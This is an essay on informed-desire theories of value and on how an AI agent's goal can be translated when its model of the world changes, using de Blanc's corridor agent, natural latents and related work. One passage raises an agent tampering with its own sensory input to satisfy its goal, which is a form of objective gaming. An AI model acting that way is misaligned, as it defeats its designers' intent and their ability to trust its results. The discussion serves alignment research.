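- desires that severe early deprivation has produced, such as a need to pile up money after a childhood in poverty.

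### A career to please one's parents

Piper illustrates the first kind with someone who wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life. He then discovers that they care more about his happiness, and don't think he has to be rich to be happy.

If Tom wants to be a stockbroker only to please his parents, learning that the career would not please them removes his reason, and he needs no special procedure. But he may have imagined their pride so often that the career now attracts him for its own sake. Brandt's test for this is whether Tom would still want to be a stockbroker if he put all thought of the consequences out of his mind. In this case he would, so learning the truth about his parents may not be enough to change what he wants.

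To follow the procedure, he pictures his mother telling him, whenever he sits down to fill in an application, that she would be just as pleased if he taught geography. He pictures a broker's ordinary day, including the hours and the telephone calls. He reminds himself that he can have his parents' approval without becoming a stockbroker. He doesn't ask his friends whether broking is a respectable job, because their opinion might influence him in a way that Brandt rules out. If the attraction fades after a month of this, his desire was irrational and he should drop it. If he still wants to be a stockbroker, his desire is rational, even though it began with a mistake about his parents.

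Piper doubts that reflecting on where a desire came from will often remove it. A rich woman who remembers her poor childhood may enjoy her money all the more, because it shows how far she has come.

### Motives that outlive their origin

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport had already explained why such desires might persist. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A student may choose a subject to please his parents and end up absorbed in it for life. By then, Allport says, the original motive is entirely lost and the means has become an end in itself.

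These are anecdotes, and they have other explanations. The sailor may have loved the sea from his first voyage, whatever he was paid. Allport also cites experiments, including one in which a researcher twice painted rats' ears with an irritating film. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than usual. The experiment shows that a habit can outlast its cause, at least for a few weeks, but not that the rats had come to value clean ears.

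Allport's better evidence against Piper's example of the rich woman who gives up her money comes from phobias. The writer W. E. Leonard traced his terror to a childhood fright with a locomotive. He could explain why he had first become afraid, but he was still afraid. Discovering where a motive came from may not weaken it if the motive no longer depends on that origin.

Whether a person *should* give up such a motive is a separate question. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, compares desires to beliefs. A man may believe out of prejudice that his neighbour is a thief, then find his own bicycle in the neighbour's shed, which gives him good grounds for the belief. Likewise, if Tom comes to enjoy following the markets, he has a reason to be a stockbroker that has nothing to do with his parents, and his desire no longer rests on the mistake that led him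 to the career.

The case is harder to judge when nothing has replaced the original reason. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap to get a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for no further reason. She couldn't justify this desire, but nobody can justify a final value, so it doesn't need revising merely because of how it began. She may still have reason to get rid of it if it wastes water or makes her late for work, just as she would if she had been born with it.

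Still, when a value began with a false belief, there is good reason to check what supports it now. Tom may say he loves the work when he is still hoping, without quite admitting it, to impress his father. Former believers may need to check the rules they have kept since childhood in the same way.

Brandt's procedure is less useful for desires that no amount of information would remove. He accepted that people learn some desires this firmly in childhood, and wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett objects that the definition would also make an alcoholic's craving rational, even if he keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Brandt could answer that drinking is still a bad choice for this man because it deprives him of nearly everything else he wants. But that criticism of his drinking comes from his other desires, and the procedure adds nothing to it.

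Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. This seems to describe Tom better if a month of reflection leaves his ambition unchanged. He has learned that the ambition doesn't depend on a mistake, but not that he has any reason for it.

### An adviser who knows everything

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asked what a fully informed person would want his actual, less informed self to want, rather than what he would want for himself. For an actual person A, Railton imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and no faults in working out how to get what he wants. Something is good for A if it satisfies an objective interest of A's, and A+ identifies those interests by considering what he would want if he had to take A's place.

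A and A+ must be separate because they need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he needs no more, but he may well want A to learn more.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and longs for a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, and milk is familiar. He is also dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even knowing how little he would enjoy them. Another traveller, Tad, has the same condition but wants clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Railton says that Tad's wants fit his interests better than Lonnie's do, whether Tad knew what was wrong or was just lucky.

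According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Lonnie-Plus merely responds to those facts.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

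Lonnie is a persuasive example, but he wants the milk largely to settle his stomach, so Hume's rule about means already explains why he should not drink it. To test whether full information can correct a final value, we need examples in which the person wants something for its own sake.

Railton also limits what his account can correct. It describes what is good for a person, not what is morally right, and he admits that some people might have an objective interest in things the rest of us find repulsive. The people who laughed at burning cats already knew that the cats were in pain. If one of them would still have enjoyed the spectacle after learning everything about cats and about himself, an adviser who cared only about his good might have advised him to attend, though we could still condemn him for going.

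### Tripe for dinner

Vivid facts can change what people want without giving them a reason to want something else. In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, someone invited to dinner who pictured what was going on inside the other guests' digestive tracts might lose any desire to eat with them, but that hardly makes it irrational to accept the invitation. Hubin describes a man who wants tripe for dinner but would stop wanting it if he kept vividly imagining where it comes from. He also describes a man who wants to spend his life with a woman but would stop wanting to if he knew every thought she had ever had. Hubin sees no reason for either man to change his plans, since the first may just be squeamish and the second insecure.

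Hubin concludes that Brandt asked whether a desire *would* survive the facts when he should have asked whether it *should*. Brandt could not accept this correction without giving up his aim of a test without value words, because deciding which desires should survive requires a value judgement.

Brandt did argue that people have reasons to prefer desires that survive full information. Other desires tend to make people less happy, and people are uncomfortable with desires that conflict with what they know. But as Hubin points out, Brandt admitted that this argument gives no reason to someone who doesn't care about happiness or about avoiding the discomfort. It also gives the man who likes tripe little reason to worry, because he can avoid the discomfort by thinking about something else while he eats.

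Railton's version handles this case better. A fully informed adviser might be too disgusted to eat tripe himself but still see that his actual self, who never thinks about cows' stomachs, would enjoy it, so he could recommend it. Railton concedes, however, that an adviser may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside. Railton treats this as a problem of measurement, since giving someone the information needed to judge his interests may change the desires we are trying to learn about.

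### Too many first kisses

Another objection is that nobody could have all the information. To compare possible lives fairly, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) repeats an example Sobel first used in the 1990s, in which the adviser has to compare all the first kisses a person might have. After experiencing several, he can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anyone. Connie Rosati and other philosophers made similar criticisms of full-information theories.

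Railton suggested that we could predict the effect of learning everything by adding up the effects of learning one thing at a time. This works only if the order of learning doesn't matter, which he called a "big 'if'". But the order does matter for some experiences, such as a first kiss.

A more modest rule avoids most of this problem. As Sobel notes, the British philosopher Bernard Williams required people only to be free of false beliefs, not to know everything. That is often enough for someone deciding what to do about a value after losing the belief behind it. Tom only has to compare how much he wants to be a stockbroker with and without his mistake about his parents. He doesn't need to know what it is like to be a whaler or a monk. But he can't use this rule to find out whether he would have preferred to be a monk, so it can remove his mistakes without giving a complete account of what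 is good for him.

### Why correct a desire at all?

Brandt and Railton connect what is good for people with what they would want. Subjectivists go further and say that things are good for people *because* they want them. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

Sobel describes how Enoch compares correcting desires to putting a new battery in a watch. A new battery can make a watch more accurate because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires made things good for her, correcting those desires could not bring them closer to what was really good. Subjectivists who appeal to corrected desires seem either to believe in a standard independent of desire or to be adjusting their theory to avoid silly results.

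Sobel answers that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what the desired thing is like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. We can design this test without believing that one flavour is really the best, because we only want her to taste each flavour as it is. Similarly, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she wants a marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would have. A subjectivist who wants to go by what the woman really wants therefore has a reason to correct her beliefs about the marriage first.

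This is the best answer to Enoch, because it justifies the correction by appeal to what it is to want something. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his argument does not damage theories that openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Brandt and Railton both presented their theories as revisions of this kind. More recently, Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that informed preference satisfaction theories are more plausible than their critics allow. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's version can hardly achieve everything Railton wanted from it.

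Sobel's answer makes the tripe case harder, because where tripe comes from is part of what tripe is like, which might suggest that the man who would be disgusted doesn't really want it either. But he wants it for its taste, and he is right about that, whereas the bride is wrong about what attracts her to the marriage. So a correction should count against a desire when it concerns a reason the person wanted the thing, or something else he cares about. If the man were a vegetarian who thought tripe was a kind of noodle, learning where it comes from would give him an excellent reason to stop eating it.

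This standard relies on values the person already has, so it cannot show that those values are right. It can still help people decide whether a vivid fact has given them a reason. Suppose a man loses his taste for pork after watching a film about a slaughterhouse. The film may have made him realise how much pigs suffer, which he cares about, or the blood may have turned his stomach. He could find out which by watching an equally bloody film of a vet saving an anaesthetised pig's life. If that put him off pork just as much, his reaction to the first film was probably squeamishness.

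## An agent whose map of the world is wrong: translating its goal

Brandt and Railton imagined people who learn all the relevant facts and then consider what they want. They assumed that whatever these people wanted before would still appear in their new picture of the world, as tripe does for the man who learns where it comes from. But sometimes the new picture leaves it out. AI researchers call the things and states in an agent's picture of the world its *ontology*. If an agent's goal refers to things in one ontology and the agent adopts a better one, it may no longer be able to tell what counts as success.

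De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Nothing it has learned gives it a reason to want a different temperature, but it can no longer work out which states of the world have the right temperature.

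Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensations, which stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might tamper with its sensory input instead of changing the world. People also care about more than what they see. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, someone looks at pictures of two possible worlds and ranks them about equally because no picture shows the genocide taking place in one of them, even though he would prefer the world without it.

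### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tested a solution on a much simpler agent. The agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and on each turn it moves one cell left or right. If it tries to move past either end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

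Most of us would say the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows that it might instead stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it expected, though he considers this a stretch. He wanted a general rule that would give a sensible answer without relying on anyone's intuition.

His rule uses a map φ from new cells to old ones. For each new cell *s*, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old cell *o*. The agent already has a utility for every old cell, so it can value a new cell by taking a weighted average:

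*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*), summed over the old cells *o*.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, here called ψ, from old cells to new ones. He looks for the pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other as well as possible. Suppose the agent is in a new cell and about to move right. It can look up the result in the new model, or it can translate its cell into old cells with φ, look up the move in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, both routes give nearly the same probabilities. The same should hold when starting from an old cell, and the two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see.

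De Blanc measures how far one set of probabilities *q* is from another set *p* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) × log [*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)]

This is zero when the two sets are the same, and it becomes large when *q* gives a low probability to something that is likely under *p*. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the tables of where an action leads in the old and new models, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ the tables of what the agent sees in each cell. Each column of a table holds the probabilities for one starting cell, and *D* for two tables is the sum over their columns. The best maps are those that minimise

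Σ [*D*(*T*₁ ‖ ψ*T*₀φ) + *D*(*T*₀ ‖ φ*T*₁ψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ),

where the sum covers the two actions, left and right. The expression ψ*T*₀φ means translating with φ, making the move in the old model and translating back with ψ.

De Blanc's program started with random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. A search like this can get stuck on a map that no small change improves, even if a very different map would be better, and the program found several such maps. De Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. The last column of the table applies his map to a goal he did not consider.

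| New cell | Matching old cells | New utility if the goal was the right end | New utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | first | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | fourth | 1 | 0 |

With its original goal, the agent goes to the right end, as it should. But the match between the models is rough. An agent that moves right from the middle of the five cells will certainly reach the fourth. If it predicts the result of this move using the old model, it gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%, because the old corridor is too short. De Blanc points out that translating a cell into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

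### The second cell

Suppose the agent had wanted to be in the second of the four cells. De Blanc's map does not depend on the agent's goal, so the old utilities 0, 1, 0, 0 become 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0.

This seemingly sensible compromise changes how the agent behaves. The agent can stay put only at the ends, so in the old corridor it could be in the second cell at most every other turn, and it didn't matter whether it stepped left or right from there. In the new corridor, alternating between the second and third cells gives it an average of about 0.75 per turn, compared with 0.5 for alternating between the first and second. It will therefore always step right from the second cell, because it now has a preference for the middle of the corridor that it didn't have before.

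It is hard to say whether this is what the agent wanted. In the old corridor, the second cell was both next to the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the second cell is next to the left end, and the third is two steps from the right end. If the agent wanted to be next to the left end, its new utilities should be 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If it wanted to be two steps from the right end, they should be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. While it believed the corridor had four cells, it would have behaved the same way with either goal, and its programmers wrote down nothing that would distinguish them. There may be no fact about which it wanted. The figure of 0.503 measures how much the middle cell resembles the old second cell in what the agent sees there and where it can go next, not any desire of the agent's.

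A person could often settle the matter by remembering why he wanted the second cell. If he wanted to be near a door at the left end, his value was instrumental, and he should choose the new second cell. If he wanted the second cell for its own sake, he would just have to decide.

The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on this problem for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious how we would want to resolve it. The right end of the corridor is one such example. The second cell is a better test of the method, which assigns it an intermediate value.

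### When nothing matches

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. It works only when both models have a finite number of states and share the same actions and senses, and it would need too much computing for large models. The two models must also have a similar structure, as two corridors do. Classical and quantum physics differ far more, so the method doesn't solve the temperature problem that de Blanc began with.

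The method is least helpful when the valued thing has no counterpart in the new model. Every new state must correspond to some mixture of old ones, so the method always produces a match, even when nothing really corresponds. Suppose an agent wants its ancestors to be happy and believes that happy ancestors send rain. It then adopts a meteorologist's model, which contains no ancestors. Rainy states in the new model behave most like the old states in which the ancestors were happy, so the method would probably match them, and the agent would start seeding clouds. We would still not know whether the agent has any reason to want rain.

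An agent that could not change its ontology at all would do no better. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes one that wants to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and it can consider only worlds in which atoms are the smallest things. When it sees evidence of protons and neutrons, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer, made of real atoms, is simulating everything it observes. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. As in Aumann's problem, an observer could not tell from the agent's behavior whether it gave a world of smaller particles a probability of zero or considered the diamonds in such a world worthless.

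One critic commenting on the article replies that the difficulty comes from defining diamond by hand in a fixed model. For example, an agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could learn it again in the same way under a new physics. This is a good reply for diamonds and programmers, which an agent can recognise when it comes across them, but it would not help with the second cell, which looks just like the cell to its right.

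### People made of atoms

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether people face the same problem. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and sofas. A prankster replaces that model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and it can't find any in the new model.

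Dai suggests that our everyday model of the world contains ourselves, other people and "dumb matter". We treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, though physics has no such labels. A person can be selfish by treating one object in this model, himself, differently from the rest. To be selfish, an agent that modelled only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was made of.

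Dai says we avoid the robot's fate by keeping the everyday model and using physics only where it helps us predict something. He doubts that this will work if people can one day copy or merge their minds. A woman who believes in one person, one vote doesn't need a theory of persons today, but she would need one if her neighbour made a thousand copies of himself before an election. Dai thinks there may be no principled way to translate our values, in which case some despair would be justified. LessWrong gives loss of faith as a clear human example, but Dai doesn't count it as a severe case because the former believer's world still contains the same people and matter.

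Several readers were unimpressed. One wrote that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. Another argued that values about large-scale things already refer to the real world. For example, light from an apple reaches a woman's eyes, she forms the idea of an apple, and she judges it good. A physical description of this process would not change her judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of this reply in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some might be horrified to think that heat doesn't really exist. Yudkowsky answers that the moving particles are the heat, just as woven threads are a sock. He says that when something we value turns out to be made of certain parts, we should by default value those parts,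 in that arrangement, as we valued the whole.

He presents this as advice about what to value, and admits that someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be equally consistent. He can appeal only to people who are still undecided, but few of them would want to end up valuing nothing. That seems enough for ordinary cases. For example, learning that her son is made of atoms doesn't affect a mother's reasons for loving him, since he can still laugh and catch cold.

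Yudkowsky gives different advice when someone's explicit theory of what is valuable depends on a factual mistake. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. A person who had decided caloric was what made warmth good should go back to the feeling for warmth she had before she heard the theory, rather than look for the nearest thing to such a fluid, such as electricity.

This is much better than matching ancestors to rain, but it only works if the agent has earlier feelings to go back to. The agent that wanted happy ancestors had none. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens born with a sense that right means whatever their all-knowing queen commands. If they found out that she sometimes makes mistakes, they would have nothing to go back to either. Going back can also lose something worth keeping. He notes that no baby is born believing that all thinking beings have rights, and that this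 belief may have come partly from the idea that God created all souls equal.

### Concepts that two models must share

Yudkowsky's default works only if we can find the valued thing in the new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when an agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. They found it encouraging that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, since a baby can do that only if it has already divided the world into roughly the things that words refer to.

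Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each of them explains how the two parts are related by something they don't observe directly, which statisticians call a latent variable. Alice's latent variable *L* is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- once she knows *L*, learning *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*);
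- she can work out *L* from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container very nearly meets both conditions. Alice can estimate it accurately from a small portion of the gas at either end. Once she knows it, knowing the exact motions of the particles at one end gives her practically no information about the motions at the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if *L* is natural, Alice can compute it from any latent variable Bob uses that fully explains how *X*₁ and *X*₂ are related. His variable must contain everything the two parts have in common, including *L*, or the explanation would be incomplete. Only a natural latent variable gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, so she must be able to compute hers from either one alone.

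The goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature may therefore be safer than de Blanc feared. If a quantum model fully explains how conditions at the two ends of the room are related, someone can compute the temperature from the model, whether or not the model contains atoms. The programmers would still have to find out how to compute it, because the theorem shows only that a translation exists.

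The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches, so once she knows which side it was in the second batch, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which it was in the first. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. It follows that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the first batch.

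However, the guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and an agent usually adopts a new model because the old one predicted something wrongly. The agent in the corridor, for example, might discover the fifth cell when it takes a step that it expects to bring it to the end and doesn't get there. So the guarantee covers only what the old model got right. Some things that people value also seem to fail the second condition. Scientists looked for eight signs of pain in crabs, but no single sign is enough to establish whether a crab is suffering.

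Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation", also from 2025, covers whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* by describing an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The notebooks should be organised so that he fetches as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the equations should go in a separate notebook so that he doesn't fetch them twice. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same information almost perfectly, their notebooks will roughly correspond, and each can translate the other's concepts.

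Demski warns that information sometimes can't be organised that well, and that the theory ignores how much thinking it takes to use the notebooks. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat wrote that he would like to understand better where such theorems apply, and to have examples less artificial than one about biased dice. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in the area.

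Even a perfect translation can leave a question of value open. An agent that wants diamonds and learns about neutrons will discover carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so the agent would have counted it as carbon before. Now it has to decide whether it cares about the difference. Arbital compares this to our uncertainty about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but then we learn that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and lack language that allows sentences inside sentences. Two people could agree about every detail of a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about whether to care for it as they would for a person.
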